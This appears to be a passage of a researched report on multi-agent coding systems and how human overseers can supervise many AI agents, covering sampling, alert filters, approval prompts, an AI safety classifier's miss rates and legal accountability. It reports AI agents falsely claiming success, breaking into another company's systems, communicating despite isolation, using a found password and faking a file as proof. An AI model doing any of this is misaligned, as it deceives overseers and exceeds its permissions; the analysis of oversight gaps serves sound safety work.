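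Cursor tried four combinations of models. In two, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.5 did both the planning and the work. In the other two, Opus 4.8 or Fable 5 planned, and Composer 2.5, a cheaper model from Cursor, did the work.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Score after four hours, all combinations | 11% to 77% | 73% to 85% |
| Commits in the first two hours, Grok 4.5 | 68,000 | about 970 |
| Merge conflicts, Grok 4.5 | more than 70,000 in under two hours | fewer than 1,000 in four hours |
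| Conflicts in the most contested file, Grok 4.5 | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate code packages, Grok 4.5 | 54 | 9 |
| Lines of code, Fable 5 with Composer 2.5 | 64,305 | 9,908 |
| Lines of code, Opus 4.8 with Composer 2.5 | 19,013 | 4,645 |

The new system did better with every combination, and all four new runs eventually reached 100 per cent. Cursor stopped the old Grok 4.5 run before the two-hour mark because conflicts were piling up faster and faster.

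Conflicts fell partly because the new run made fewer commits. The old run had about one conflict per commit. At its early pace, the new run would have made about 1,900 commits in four hours, so it may have had as many as one conflict for every two commits. Lin suspects most of the old run's commits were busywork, and the amount of code supports that suspicion. With Fable 5 as planner, both systems passed the whole test suite, but the old one needed more than six times as much code.

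Both systems already had planners and workers, so the gain is evidence about coordination rather than about the role split. Cursor changed many things at once, including how agents review each other's work, a change Lin thinks contributed a lot to quality. The results are also Cursor's own, and the company seems to have run each combination once. The code that Lin links to comes from another run, in which Opus 4.8 was apparently both planner and worker.

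The role split let Cursor save money by using a cheaper model for most of the work. The run with Opus 4.8 as planner and Composer 2.5 as worker cost $1,339. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that Opus 4.8 alone cost $5,153, nearly four times as much, though Cursor graded that run only informally. GPT-5.5 in both roles cost $10,565. Token prices explain only part of the difference between the GPT-5.5 run and the cheapest run, because the GPT-5.5 run also used 14.7 billion tokens, compared with 2.6 billion.

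A cheaper planner doesn't always make the whole job cheaper. Planning with Fable 5 cost slightly less than with Opus 4.8, but its workers used several times as many tokens, and the run cost $2,234. This may be because shorter plans left more for the workers to figure out.

### How two planners build the same thing twice

Suppose the engineer's root planner assigns refunds to one sub-planner and gift vouchers to another. Both parts need code that converts between currencies. Each sub-planner sees only its own part, so each has a worker write a converter. One converter rounds to the nearest cent and the other rounds down. Both pass their own tests, but a refund for a ticket bought with a voucher may be off by a cent.

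Small, separate contexts are one of the main benefits of dividing roles, but they also hide this kind of duplication. The old Grok 4.5 run ended up with three separate SQL packages. In the new system, planners must make design decisions themselves before delegating and ensure that no two parts of the tree decide the same question. In the engineer's case, the root planner would decide how to convert currencies or give that decision to one sub-planner.

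Planner agents that know about each other can still disagree and keep undoing each other's changes. Cursor has them record decisions in shared design documents, and code that depends on a decision references the document. If two documents conflict, another agent merges them. The compiler checks the references, so the change reaches all the code that relied on either version.

When two workers change the same lines, a neutral agent now combines the changes. Lin says that workers are bad at this and tend to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own. In January he had written that workers could handle conflicts themselves, so the integrator was unnecessary. He doesn't explain the change of view. The browser may have been easier to divide, since he told Willison that most of its commits had no conflicts.

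The neutral agent does some of what the integrator did, but it handles only changes that conflict. If one commit in 20 has a conflict and each conflict takes 30 seconds, 1,000 commits require 25 minutes of its time, compared with more than eight hours if it spent 30 seconds on every commit. Shared documents save even more time, because they settle many questions before anyone writes code. Stafford Beer separated coordination from control for much the same reason.

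Cursor's results therefore support coordinating agents through shared records and a specialist that handles conflicts, but nobody has isolated the effect. OWL, a research system from 2025, has a coordinator as well as a planner and workers. To test whether the separate coordinator helps, researchers would have to merge it with the planner and change nothing else.

### Experiments that merge or remove a role

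*AblateCell* (Xia, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests the split between planning and execution more directly. It describes a system that reproduces published models of how cells respond to genetic changes, then removes parts of each model to see which ones matter. A planner breaks the job into steps, looks up relevant knowledge and writes detailed instructions, including file locations and expected outputs. A separate coding agent writes and runs the programs, and fixes them when they fail.

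The full system completed 88.9 per cent of its tasks. When one agent did both the planning and the coding, the completion rate fell to 65.4 per cent and model costs rose by 55 per cent. If the cost is an average per attempt, each completed task cost about twice as much. Higher spending therefore doesn't explain the full system's advantage, though it is a common problem in comparisons between teams and single agents. But the test covered only three code repositories in one field, and the researchers were testing their own design.

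*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) separates planning from progress tracking within a single orchestrator. The orchestrator keeps one record of known facts, guesses and the plan. It uses a second to track whether the task is finished, whether the team is repeating itself or making progress, and which agent should do what next. If the team remains stuck for more than two rounds, the orchestrator returns to the first record and revises the plan.

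Replacing this orchestrator with a simpler one reduced performance by 31 per cent on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, files and calculations. Removing any one of the four workers reduced it by 21 to 39 per cent. But the simpler orchestrator only chose which agent went next. It couldn't plan, give explicit instructions or detect loops. The 31 per cent drop reflects the loss of all these functions together, so we can't tell how much came from keeping one record instead of two. The workers also ran on GPT-4o, which is now very old.

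*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) enforced a stricter separation. Its orchestrators could divide a task, create workers and combine results, but couldn't use tools or solve anything themselves. Ten models took turns as orchestrator with the same pool of workers. Their average scores over eight kinds of task ranged from 25 to 50 out of 100, so the quality of the orchestrator clearly mattered.

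Most of the single agents tested were smaller models, so comparing them with the best orchestrators would be unfair. Claude Haiku 4.5, however, appears in both groups. It averaged 33.1 as an orchestrator and 23.8 alone, and did better as an orchestrator on six of the eight tasks. It did better alone on the other two, downloading sets of files and tracing the cause of system failures. Its team could also draw on other models and probably used more computing power, so the separation may not explain the whole difference.

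An AI judge also rated how well the orchestrators divided the task, delegated it and combined the results. Combining got the lowest ratings overall. This step is needed only because the task is divided, since a single agent has no other agents' work to reconcile with its own.

Even a much reduced form of task command can be too hard for some models. In one experiment in *SwarmResearch* (2026), the orchestrator wrote no instructions and only chose which earlier solution the next worker should build on. MiniMax-M2.5 worked as a subagent but struggled to make this choice, so the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as orchestrator. Kim and colleagues had found a slight advantage in giving the better model to the workers instead. Which role should get the better model probably depends on whether choosing a direction or carrying it out is the harder part of the task.

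Lin suspects that splitting planning from execution helps mainly because each agent has less to keep track of, and that parallel work matters less. Tests of Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, fit this explanation. According to the technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a single agent solved 60.6 per cent of the tasks in BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, and a team with an orchestrator solved 78.4 per cent. But a single agent that discarded its accumulated history when it ran out of room solved 74.9 per cent, so on this test better memory management could provide 14.3 of the team's 17.8-point gain without any division of roles.

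### Will agents organise themselves?

Ethan Mollick, who teaches managers, used to expect that people would have to design teams of agents as carefully as companies. In *The Dot and the Swarm* (October 2026), a post in his newsletter One Useful Thing, he says he was wrong. He compares designing these teams to prompting, where people wrote elaborate step-by-step instructions until newer models became better at planning the steps themselves. He also thinks much of management deals with human problems. Staff have their own goals and may be reluctant to share what they know, whereas agents don't seek promotion or protect their turf.

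His main example is the proof OpenAI announced in September 2026 for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Thousands of agents worked for 88 hours and sent each other about 2.7 million messages, or roughly 500 a minute, too many for any human manager to pick out the ones that mattered.

This is impressive evidence that agents can handle much of their own task command. It is weaker evidence against separation in general, because OpenAI still set the goals, gave different groups different problems, redirected them once and had its coding agent Codex carry the best ideas between groups. We don't know whether a team with designed roles would have needed more or less time. Mollick himself isn't sure how well self-organising agents handle the long, routine work that fills most of an organisation's time.

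Cursor's equal agents organised themselves badly, but they ran on models from late 2025, and newer models may not need the same roles. A fair test would run one current model on a job like the SQLite rebuild, with and without designed roles, on the same budget.

Some developers train models to organise teams of agents. Moonshot's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* claims that the structure of its agent teams is "designed by AI itself". The orchestrator decides how many workers to create, when to start them and what each should specialise in. Moonshot's K2.5 could direct up to 100 workers, and its successor K2.6 up to 300.

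Moonshot trained the K2.5 orchestrator through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. It kept the workers unchanged during this training, because otherwise it would be hard to tell whether a failure was the orchestrator's fault or a worker's. The orchestrator's reward had three parts:

reward = λ₁ × workers created + λ₂ × subtasks finished + quality of the result

The first part rewarded creating workers because orchestrators otherwise tended to fall back on a single agent, which Moonshot calls "serial collapse". But this encouraged orchestrators to start many pointless workers, so the second part rewarded finished subtasks. Moonshot gradually reduced both weights, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero, so by the end only the quality of the result counted.

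Training also limited the number of steps on the slowest path. If the orchestrator takes one step and three workers then take 4, 5 and 20 steps in parallel, the count is 1 + 20 = 21. Dividing the workers' 29 steps into 10, 10 and 9 reduces the count to 11. The orchestrator therefore benefited from creating extra workers only if they shortened the longest part.

The model learned a good deal of organisation this way, but people had fixed the basic separation between an orchestrator and its workers in advance. The results are also Moonshot's own, and there are few others to compare them with. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), found no other industrial system whose developer had disclosed training the orchestrator this way.

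In *The Era of Agentic Organization*, Chi, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested something similar on a small scale. They trained one small model to play both organiser and worker when solving a problem. The organiser could hand part of the problem to a worker, continue thinking and collect the answer later. The workers had no tools, so this was divided reasoning rather than a full team of agents.

One task was to find four ways of combining given numbers to reach a target. The trained model found all four in 89.0 per cent of cases, compared with 68.6 and 70.5 per cent for two methods without an organiser. It also solved 89.4 per cent of small Sudoku puzzles, which it hadn't trained on, compared with 84.2 per cent for independent parallel attempts and 65.7 per cent for a single line of thought. On one set of maths problems, it was about as accurate as parallel attempts but took 28 per cent less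 time, measured in sequential steps.

The researchers had first shown the model examples of how an organiser and workers cooperate. Without these examples, it learned to hand out work but ran only one part at a time, and its success rate on the number task was 64.8 per cent, no better than without an organiser. Like Moonshot's orchestrator, it needed human help to learn that working in parallel was worthwhile. Both findings support Mollick's view that models can learn to organise, but they don't show that models will find a good division of roles unaided.

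### Keeping to the original purpose

Dividing roles could make agents more likely to lose sight of what the engineer wanted, since a worker may know only its own task. To test this, researchers would have to give one agent and a team the same job and limits, then count how often each broke the limits. None of the studies above does this, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

Single agents also drift. Cursor's first agent lost track of the browser while working alone, and in Kim and colleagues' tests, single agents overlooked what they had already established more often than teams with an orchestrator did.

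However, Cursor's agents departed from the aim of building a browser from scratch. They used an existing library for arranging elements on a page instead of writing their own. One agent also added an existing JavaScript engine rather than wait for the one other agents were still writing. The second case resulted directly from the division of work, since a single agent wouldn't have had to wait for others.

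The first case may have more to do with how Cursor stated the goal. Lin told Willison that he had never specified which parts the agents had to write themselves. In a later run, he fixed the problem by listing libraries they mustn't use. A single agent could have misread the original instructions just as easily. But nobody could steer Cursor's system during a run, only stop it, so a badly stated goal could misdirect hundreds of agents for a week.

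This makes it risky to separate goals from tasks so completely that whoever set the goal can't revise it. Limits should also reach every agent unchanged. Cursor's new system gives each agent a "Field Guide" when it starts, which the agents write and edit themselves. That works for lessons about the code, but the engineer's rule that no agent may touch card numbers belongs in a read-only file.

A separate agent seems useful for judging whether the work is finished. After Cursor merged the roles and dropped its judge, the lead agent claimed too early that it had finished, though overload may also have contributed. Anthropic found that a separate evaluator was still too generous towards AI-generated work, but that making it more sceptical was much easier than making an agent critical of its own output. Anthropic's finding comes from an engineer's experience building web pages and apps, not from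 a measured comparison.

Agents that coordinate better can still exceed their limits. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Mollick points out that these agents had formed teams in ways nobody planned, had not left the work to others, and in some cases had sacrificed their own scores for the group.

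## How can overseers cover more agents without reading everything, and what do they miss?

An engineer who lets an orchestrator command and coordinate tasks may still face more output than she can read. She can read a sample, have software flag what looks suspicious, share the work with a colleague or rely on summaries. Each method saves her time by leaving some of the output unread, and misses different mistakes.

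### Reading a sample

Suppose the engineer's agents carry out 10,000 actions a day, such as edits, commands and messages, and she reviews a random 5 per cent of them. If an agent makes the same mistake 20 times, the chance that her sample includes at least one instance is

1 − 0.95^20 = 64 per cent

She has a 5 per cent chance of catching a mistake that happens only once. She will therefore probably notice within a day or two that an agent rounds every refund down, but miss the one command that deletes a table of customers. These figures also assume that she recognises every mistake she reads. If she recognises four out of five, her chance of catching the repeated mistake falls to 56 per cent.

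Sampling is better for estimating how often agents go wrong. The accuracy of the estimate depends mainly on how many actions the overseer reads, so reading 500 is about as informative when there are 100,000 actions as when there are 10,000. But a clean sample is only weak evidence that there are no rare errors. If 30 of 10,000 daily actions are harmful, a random sample of 500 will miss all of them about one day in five.

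She can use the same reading time better by sorting the actions first. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and sending irreversible or unusual ones to people. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 actions are irreversible. If she reads all 200 and a random 300 of the rest, she is certain to see a one-off irreversible mistake, but her chance of seeing an ordinary mistake that occurs 20 times falls from 64 to 46 per cent. The method also depends on sorting the actions correctly, and an agent that mistakes a shared database for a test copy could label deleting it as harmless.

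### Alerts

Software can also check every action and alert the engineer to suspicious ones. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 actions are harmful, and a filter flags 90 per cent of the harmful actions and 2 per cent of the harmless ones:

real alerts = 10 × 0.90 = 9

false alarms = 9,990 × 0.02 = about 200

The overseer gets about 209 alerts a day, which take her seven hours to review at two minutes each. Reading a random 500 actions at the same pace would take nearly 17 hours and find half a harmful action on average, so reviewing the filter's alerts is far more efficient. But only one alert in 23 points to a harmful action, and after a few days she may start to dismiss alerts without looking closely.

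The false alarms take up nearly all of her time. A filter that caught all 10 harmful actions would add only one alert. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.4 per cent of harmless actions instead of 2 per cent, she would have about 49 alerts in total and just over an hour and a half of work. Her workload still grows with the number of agents. If she doubles that number and nothing else changes, the original filter produces 14 hours of work a day.

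### Approval prompts

An approval prompt stops an agent until a person allows an action. By default, Claude Code used to ask before running commands or changing files. In principle, this lets the user stop anything dangerous, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the prompts. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 per cent.

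Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through, showed each of them one prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. About 17 per cent refused when the prompt came early in a session, but only about 5 per cent did when it came after 50 or more others.

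The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what for. They also weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. People may be more careful with their own systems, but even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss most.

Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts work. This rate is only loosely comparable with the one for prompts, since people can reject a plan because they prefer a different design rather than because it is dangerous. Still, a plan covers many actions at once, and reading it properly is more realistic than reading a hundred prompts.

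On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. In this mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without asking. Most other actions, such as running commands, go to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow them. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

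The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved and allowed 6 that a tester had refused. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

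The classifier's two stages show the trade-off between false alarms and misses. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff and on 52 real cases in which an agent went further than the user wanted.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overeager actions let through |
|---|---|---|
| Quick first check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| With a second, slower check of whatever the first one flags | 0.4% | 17% |

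The second check removes most of the false alarms but lets through more of the actions it should stop. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history. The 17 per cent is a rough figure because it is based on only 52 cases. Anthropic concedes that auto mode may be worse for someone who reads every prompt carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

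Anthropic built the classifier to stop dangerous actions, not to find faulty work. If an agent's edit makes the refund code pay out the wrong amount, the classifier never checks it, because the edit stays inside the project. Auto mode may even increase the amount of code people have to review, since Anthropic says business customers who use it produce about 25 per cent more pull requests.

### Sharing the requests

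Two overseers can keep agents waiting for less time if they answer requests from a shared queue. Suppose each has her own group of agents, requests arrive at random, each takes 4 minutes on average, and both overseers are busy 80 per cent of the time. In the standard queueing model, where requests keep arriving at the same rate however many are waiting, the average wait is

separate queues: 4 × 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 16 minutes

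shared queue: 4 × 0.8² / (1 − 0.8²) = 7.1 minutes

When two overseers have separate queues, about a quarter of the time one is idle while a request waits for the other. Sharing one queue eliminates this waste without anyone working faster.

But the overseer who answers may not know the case. If reading up on what the agent was doing adds 30 seconds to the average request, the wait in the shared queue rises to 19 minutes, which is longer than with separate queues. If it adds a full minute, the two overseers are busy all the time and the queue keeps growing. An overseer who gives a quick answer instead may contradict what her colleague told the agent an hour earlier. A sensible compromise is for each overseer to answer her own agents first and help with the other's only when none of her own are waiting.

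*Beyond Robot Fan-Out* (Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, 2010) tested what a second operator adds when people direct robots. In the experiment, 48 people searched a simulated area for explosives, 16 alone and 32 in pairs. Half of the individuals and half of the pairs had six robots that searched buildings for bombs. The others also had eight robots that swept the ground outside for mines. Both members of a pair saw the same map, could message each other and could command any robot.

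| Average over the first 20 minutes | One person | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| Robots in use, out of six | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| Bombs found with six robots | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| Mines found with 14 robots | 28 | 30.5 |

The second person added far less than the first achieved alone. Whetten and colleagues attribute this partly to the task. There were only five buildings to search, and most of the mines lay around the entrances, so the remaining mines were harder to find. Adding an overseer likewise won't help much when a team of coding agents has run out of work that can be divided.

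In the task with 14 robots, people working in pairs answered 42 per cent more questions from a simulated commander than people working alone, and reported 27 per cent less time pressure. Each person in a pair also had over 35 per cent fewer robots in use. A falling fan-out can therefore mean that people have time to spare rather than that they are doing badly.

Nobody assigned roles, but in many pairs one person took on most of the mines while the other searched the buildings. On average, the partner who found more mines found 26 and the other found 4. Pairs that divided the mine-sweeping robots more unequally found more mines. The correlation was 0.89, but it comes from only eight pairs, and there was no such relationship for bombs.

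Whetten and colleagues then used a simulation to study the value of spare time. One operator with ten robots was fully occupied, while two operators with five each could attend to a robot before its performance had dropped very far. The two operators did better, even when communication reduced their output by 20 per cent. The result depends on the assumption that a little extra attention improves a robot's work, and the best amount of spare time (half, in this case) depends on the other settings. For an engineer, extra attention would mean reading an agent's work before it asks for help. Neither the experiment nor the simulation measured whether spare time helps people catch mistakes.

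### Reading summaries

An orchestrator can reduce the reading by summarising what its workers have done. In the travel-planning example in *OrchVis*, the user first sees only three goals: the flight, the hotel and the itinerary. The display hides their subgoals, and which agent has which task, until the user opens them. It then shows progress on each goal rather than what each agent is doing.

If the flight clashes with an evening show, the system marks the two goals and opens a panel that shows which agents' results conflict. It suggests repairs and predicts their costs and risks. Only the affected part of the plan pauses while the user decides.

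A person who checks three goals instead of dozens of actions could supervise many more agents. But the evidence for this design is one worked example and earlier user studies in which people preferred an orchestrator to directing several agents themselves. They may prefer it because it takes less effort, so their preference doesn't show that they catch as many mistakes with it. The ParallelPilot trial suggests they may not, since the tool's dashboard left some developers knowing less about the code.

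*OrchVis* also recommends hiding the steps towards a goal once the agents have achieved it. This is risky when it matters how they achieved it. Suppose the engineer's agents couldn't log in to the old database, so one of them searched the computer for another password and used it. The records are now in the new database, so the goal counts as achieved and she has no reason to open the hidden steps.

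Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because a plausible justification could lead it to allow something dangerous. When Anthropic also gave it the explanations and the results of earlier actions, it became worse at spotting overeager behaviour. People may respond differently, but an engineer who normally reads summaries has good reason to check some of them against the actions.

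### Bad news that fades on the way up

Suppose a worker reports that refunds work for card payments, but that it couldn't test refunds for tickets bought with vouchers. Its orchestrator, which has four reports to combine, writes that refunds are finished apart from some testing. The engineer's dashboard then shows refunds as finished. Each version is shorter than the one before, and the last one omits the untested voucher refunds, even though no one lied or deliberately hid the problem.

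People in organisations also soften bad news on purpose, to avoid upsetting a superior or taking the blame. Psychologists call the reluctance to pass on bad news the "mum effect". AI agents have no career to protect, but they can tend to please, which can keep them from questioning an instruction. The same tendency may lead an orchestrator to describe a result as closer to what the engineer asked for than it is. Cursor's early agents made badly wrong claims of success, though nobody knows how much of this came from a tendency to please rather than poor checking.

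A fixed form for reports makes omissions easier to see. Reid and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that asks a booking agent for a flight to Sydney. The request seems complete in plain text, so the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the request is a form with empty fields for the airport and class, the booking agent stops and asks. The engineer could likewise require every report to list what the agent didn't test and where it departed from the plan. The agent would then have to address both subjects, though it could still fill in the fields wrongly.

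### Errors that corrections hide

Good checking can make an agent look better than it is. Azevedo calls this masking. In his example, an agent gets 66.7 per cent of its work right, and a reviewer catches and corrects 70 per cent of its errors:

quality after correction = 0.667 + 0.333 × 0.70 = 0.90

An engineer who sees only the finished work, after review, would think the agent is right 90 per cent of the time, when its real record is about 67 per cent. If the agent gets worse and only half of its work is right, the finished work is still right 85 per cent of the time, so a large decline looks small. If she then concludes that the agent needs less checking, and the reviewer catches only 35 per cent of the errors, the share of finished work that is right drops to about 68 per cent.

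Azevedo therefore argues that an agent's freedom should depend on its record before correction. An orchestrator that quietly repairs its workers' mistakes destroys this record unless it keeps the first versions or at least counts the repairs. The number of repairs is lower than the number of errors because it leaves out those the reviewer missed. In the example, 33 of every 100 pieces of work are wrong, but the reviewer makes only about 23 corrections.

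To estimate how many errors a reviewer misses, Reid and colleagues recommend planting known errors in the work and measuring how many the reviewer finds. If an engineer plants 20 and the reviewer finds 14, the catch rate is about 70 per cent, so 23 corrections imply roughly 23 / 0.70 = 33 errors, of which about 10 were missed. This estimate is too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. A colleague can also plant errors in the work the engineer reviews herself. If she finds fewer of them as the number of agents grows, that is a direct sign that she is overseeing too many.

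### Reviewers with the same blind spots

A second AI model can check far more work than a person can, but it may make the same mistakes as the model it is checking. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models that both answered a question wrongly gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. An engineer who relies on disagreement between models to reveal errors would miss those cases. Some of this agreement would occur by chance if the questions offered only a few possible answers, so the figure may not apply to code, where there are many more ways to be wrong.

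When several agents discuss a question before they vote, some may also abandon a correct answer because most of the others disagree. Reid and colleagues suggest having each agent answer before it sees the others' answers, and using models with different training. In the tests described above, Anthropic's classifier ran on one of the company's own Claude models. Withholding the agent's explanations protects the classifier from bad arguments, but not from a mistaken belief that both models share.

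Using different models doesn't guarantee that they will catch each other's mistakes, however. AI Village is a public experiment in which models from several companies work together and share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name instead of reporting that there was no list. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them that it wasn't real.

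### Workers left running and messages outside the hierarchy

In the AI Village case, the false belief spread through a shared file, so an overseer who read only the messages between agents could have missed the step that made the belief convincing. Agents can also influence each other through notes, shared memory or code comments, which may not appear in a report to their orchestrator. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated extensively during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

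Reid and colleagues recommend labelling each shared file with its creator and the evidence behind it, which would have made the empty contact list stand out. They also suggest mapping which agents exchange information, but such a map covers only the channels that someone thought to monitor.

Stopping an orchestrator doesn't necessarily stop its workers. If the engineer shuts down one of her three orchestrators because it misunderstood the task, its four workers may keep changing the booking records. She may not know they exist, and they no longer have an orchestrator to report to.

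The most direct remedy is to make shutting down an agent also shut down every agent below it. Reid and colleagues also recommend time limits, so that an orphaned worker stops by itself, and caps on the number of agents and the resources they can use. With a 30-minute limit, the engineer's four workers could still do up to two hours of unsupervised work in total. Shorter limits reduce this but more often interrupt agents that are working properly. If she withdraws a permission, the change also has to reach agents that are already running.

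Layers can also make an instruction look more authoritative than it is. A worker receives orders from an orchestrator in the same form as a lead agent receives them from a person. If the orchestrator decides by itself to delete old records and delegates the job to a worker, a check of the worker alone will show that it is following orders. Anthropic therefore has its classifier check the task when an agent delegates it. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did, because a malicious web page could have misled the subagent. If this second check finds a problem, the lead agent still gets the results, but with a warning attached.

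### Who answers for the result?

A company remains legally responsible for work it delegates to agents. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The engineer's company likewise can't blame a lost booking on agent 7, even if nobody there saw what it did.

Because people can't approve every action in a long chain, international guidance on agents from 2026 recommends that they make decisions at set points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Singapore's government framework, for example, lists high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. The engineer might approve the plan, the switch to the new database and the deletion of the old one, and let the agents do everything in between. The guidance also allows for fewer approvals as agents prove reliable.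 Masking complicates this, because the agents' finished work may look reliable only because of the approvals and corrections.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Overseers must be able to disregard or override a system's output and to stop the system. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

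Even then, many agents may fall outside Article 14. The Act classifies a system as high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or its intended use is in a listed area, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that moves ticket bookings probably meets neither condition. Article 14 also doesn't limit how many systems one person can oversee. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to agents, which companies deploy to work largely without people.

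*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) argues that agents act too fast and too often for the span of control of the person legally responsible for them. According to the paper, this already strains accountability when one person oversees one agent, and becomes acute with many. The paper considers AI monitors insufficient because a monitor can fail in the same ways as the agents it watches, and because noticing a problem doesn't by itself prevent it.

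One approach is to have the responsible person decide in advance. Someone who sets the prices at which a computer may buy and sell shares is responsible for the trades, even though the computer makes them later. Blycha and colleagues propose a similar system. The responsible person approves legal rules for an agent, software checks each action against them before it happens, and only cases that the rules don't settle go to the person. If too many cases reach that person, the system narrows what the agent may do or requires a second approver.

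Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that rules written in advance can miss things. An agent that runs a shop could respect a limit on the value of each sale and still mislead customers about prices. The researchers also propose having an AI model check actions against standards written in ordinary language, but that model could miss the same problems as the agent. They designed the system themselves, and the simulations meant to measure how well it works are still to come.

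The proposal also covers agents that keep acting after someone has withdrawn their authority. Their actions in that time may still bind the organisation, so the system would record both when the authority ended and when the agents stopped. In the engineer's case, that record would show how long the four orphaned workers had kept changing bookings.

The system would record the approver's name with every approval, so that even reflexive approvals would leave a trace. This would help a court decide who had approved a harmful action. It wouldn't give the approver more time to read, and Blycha and colleagues say their system can't ensure the quality of that person's judgment. If the engineer has to approve 209 actions in a day, her name will be on all of them whether or not she understood them.
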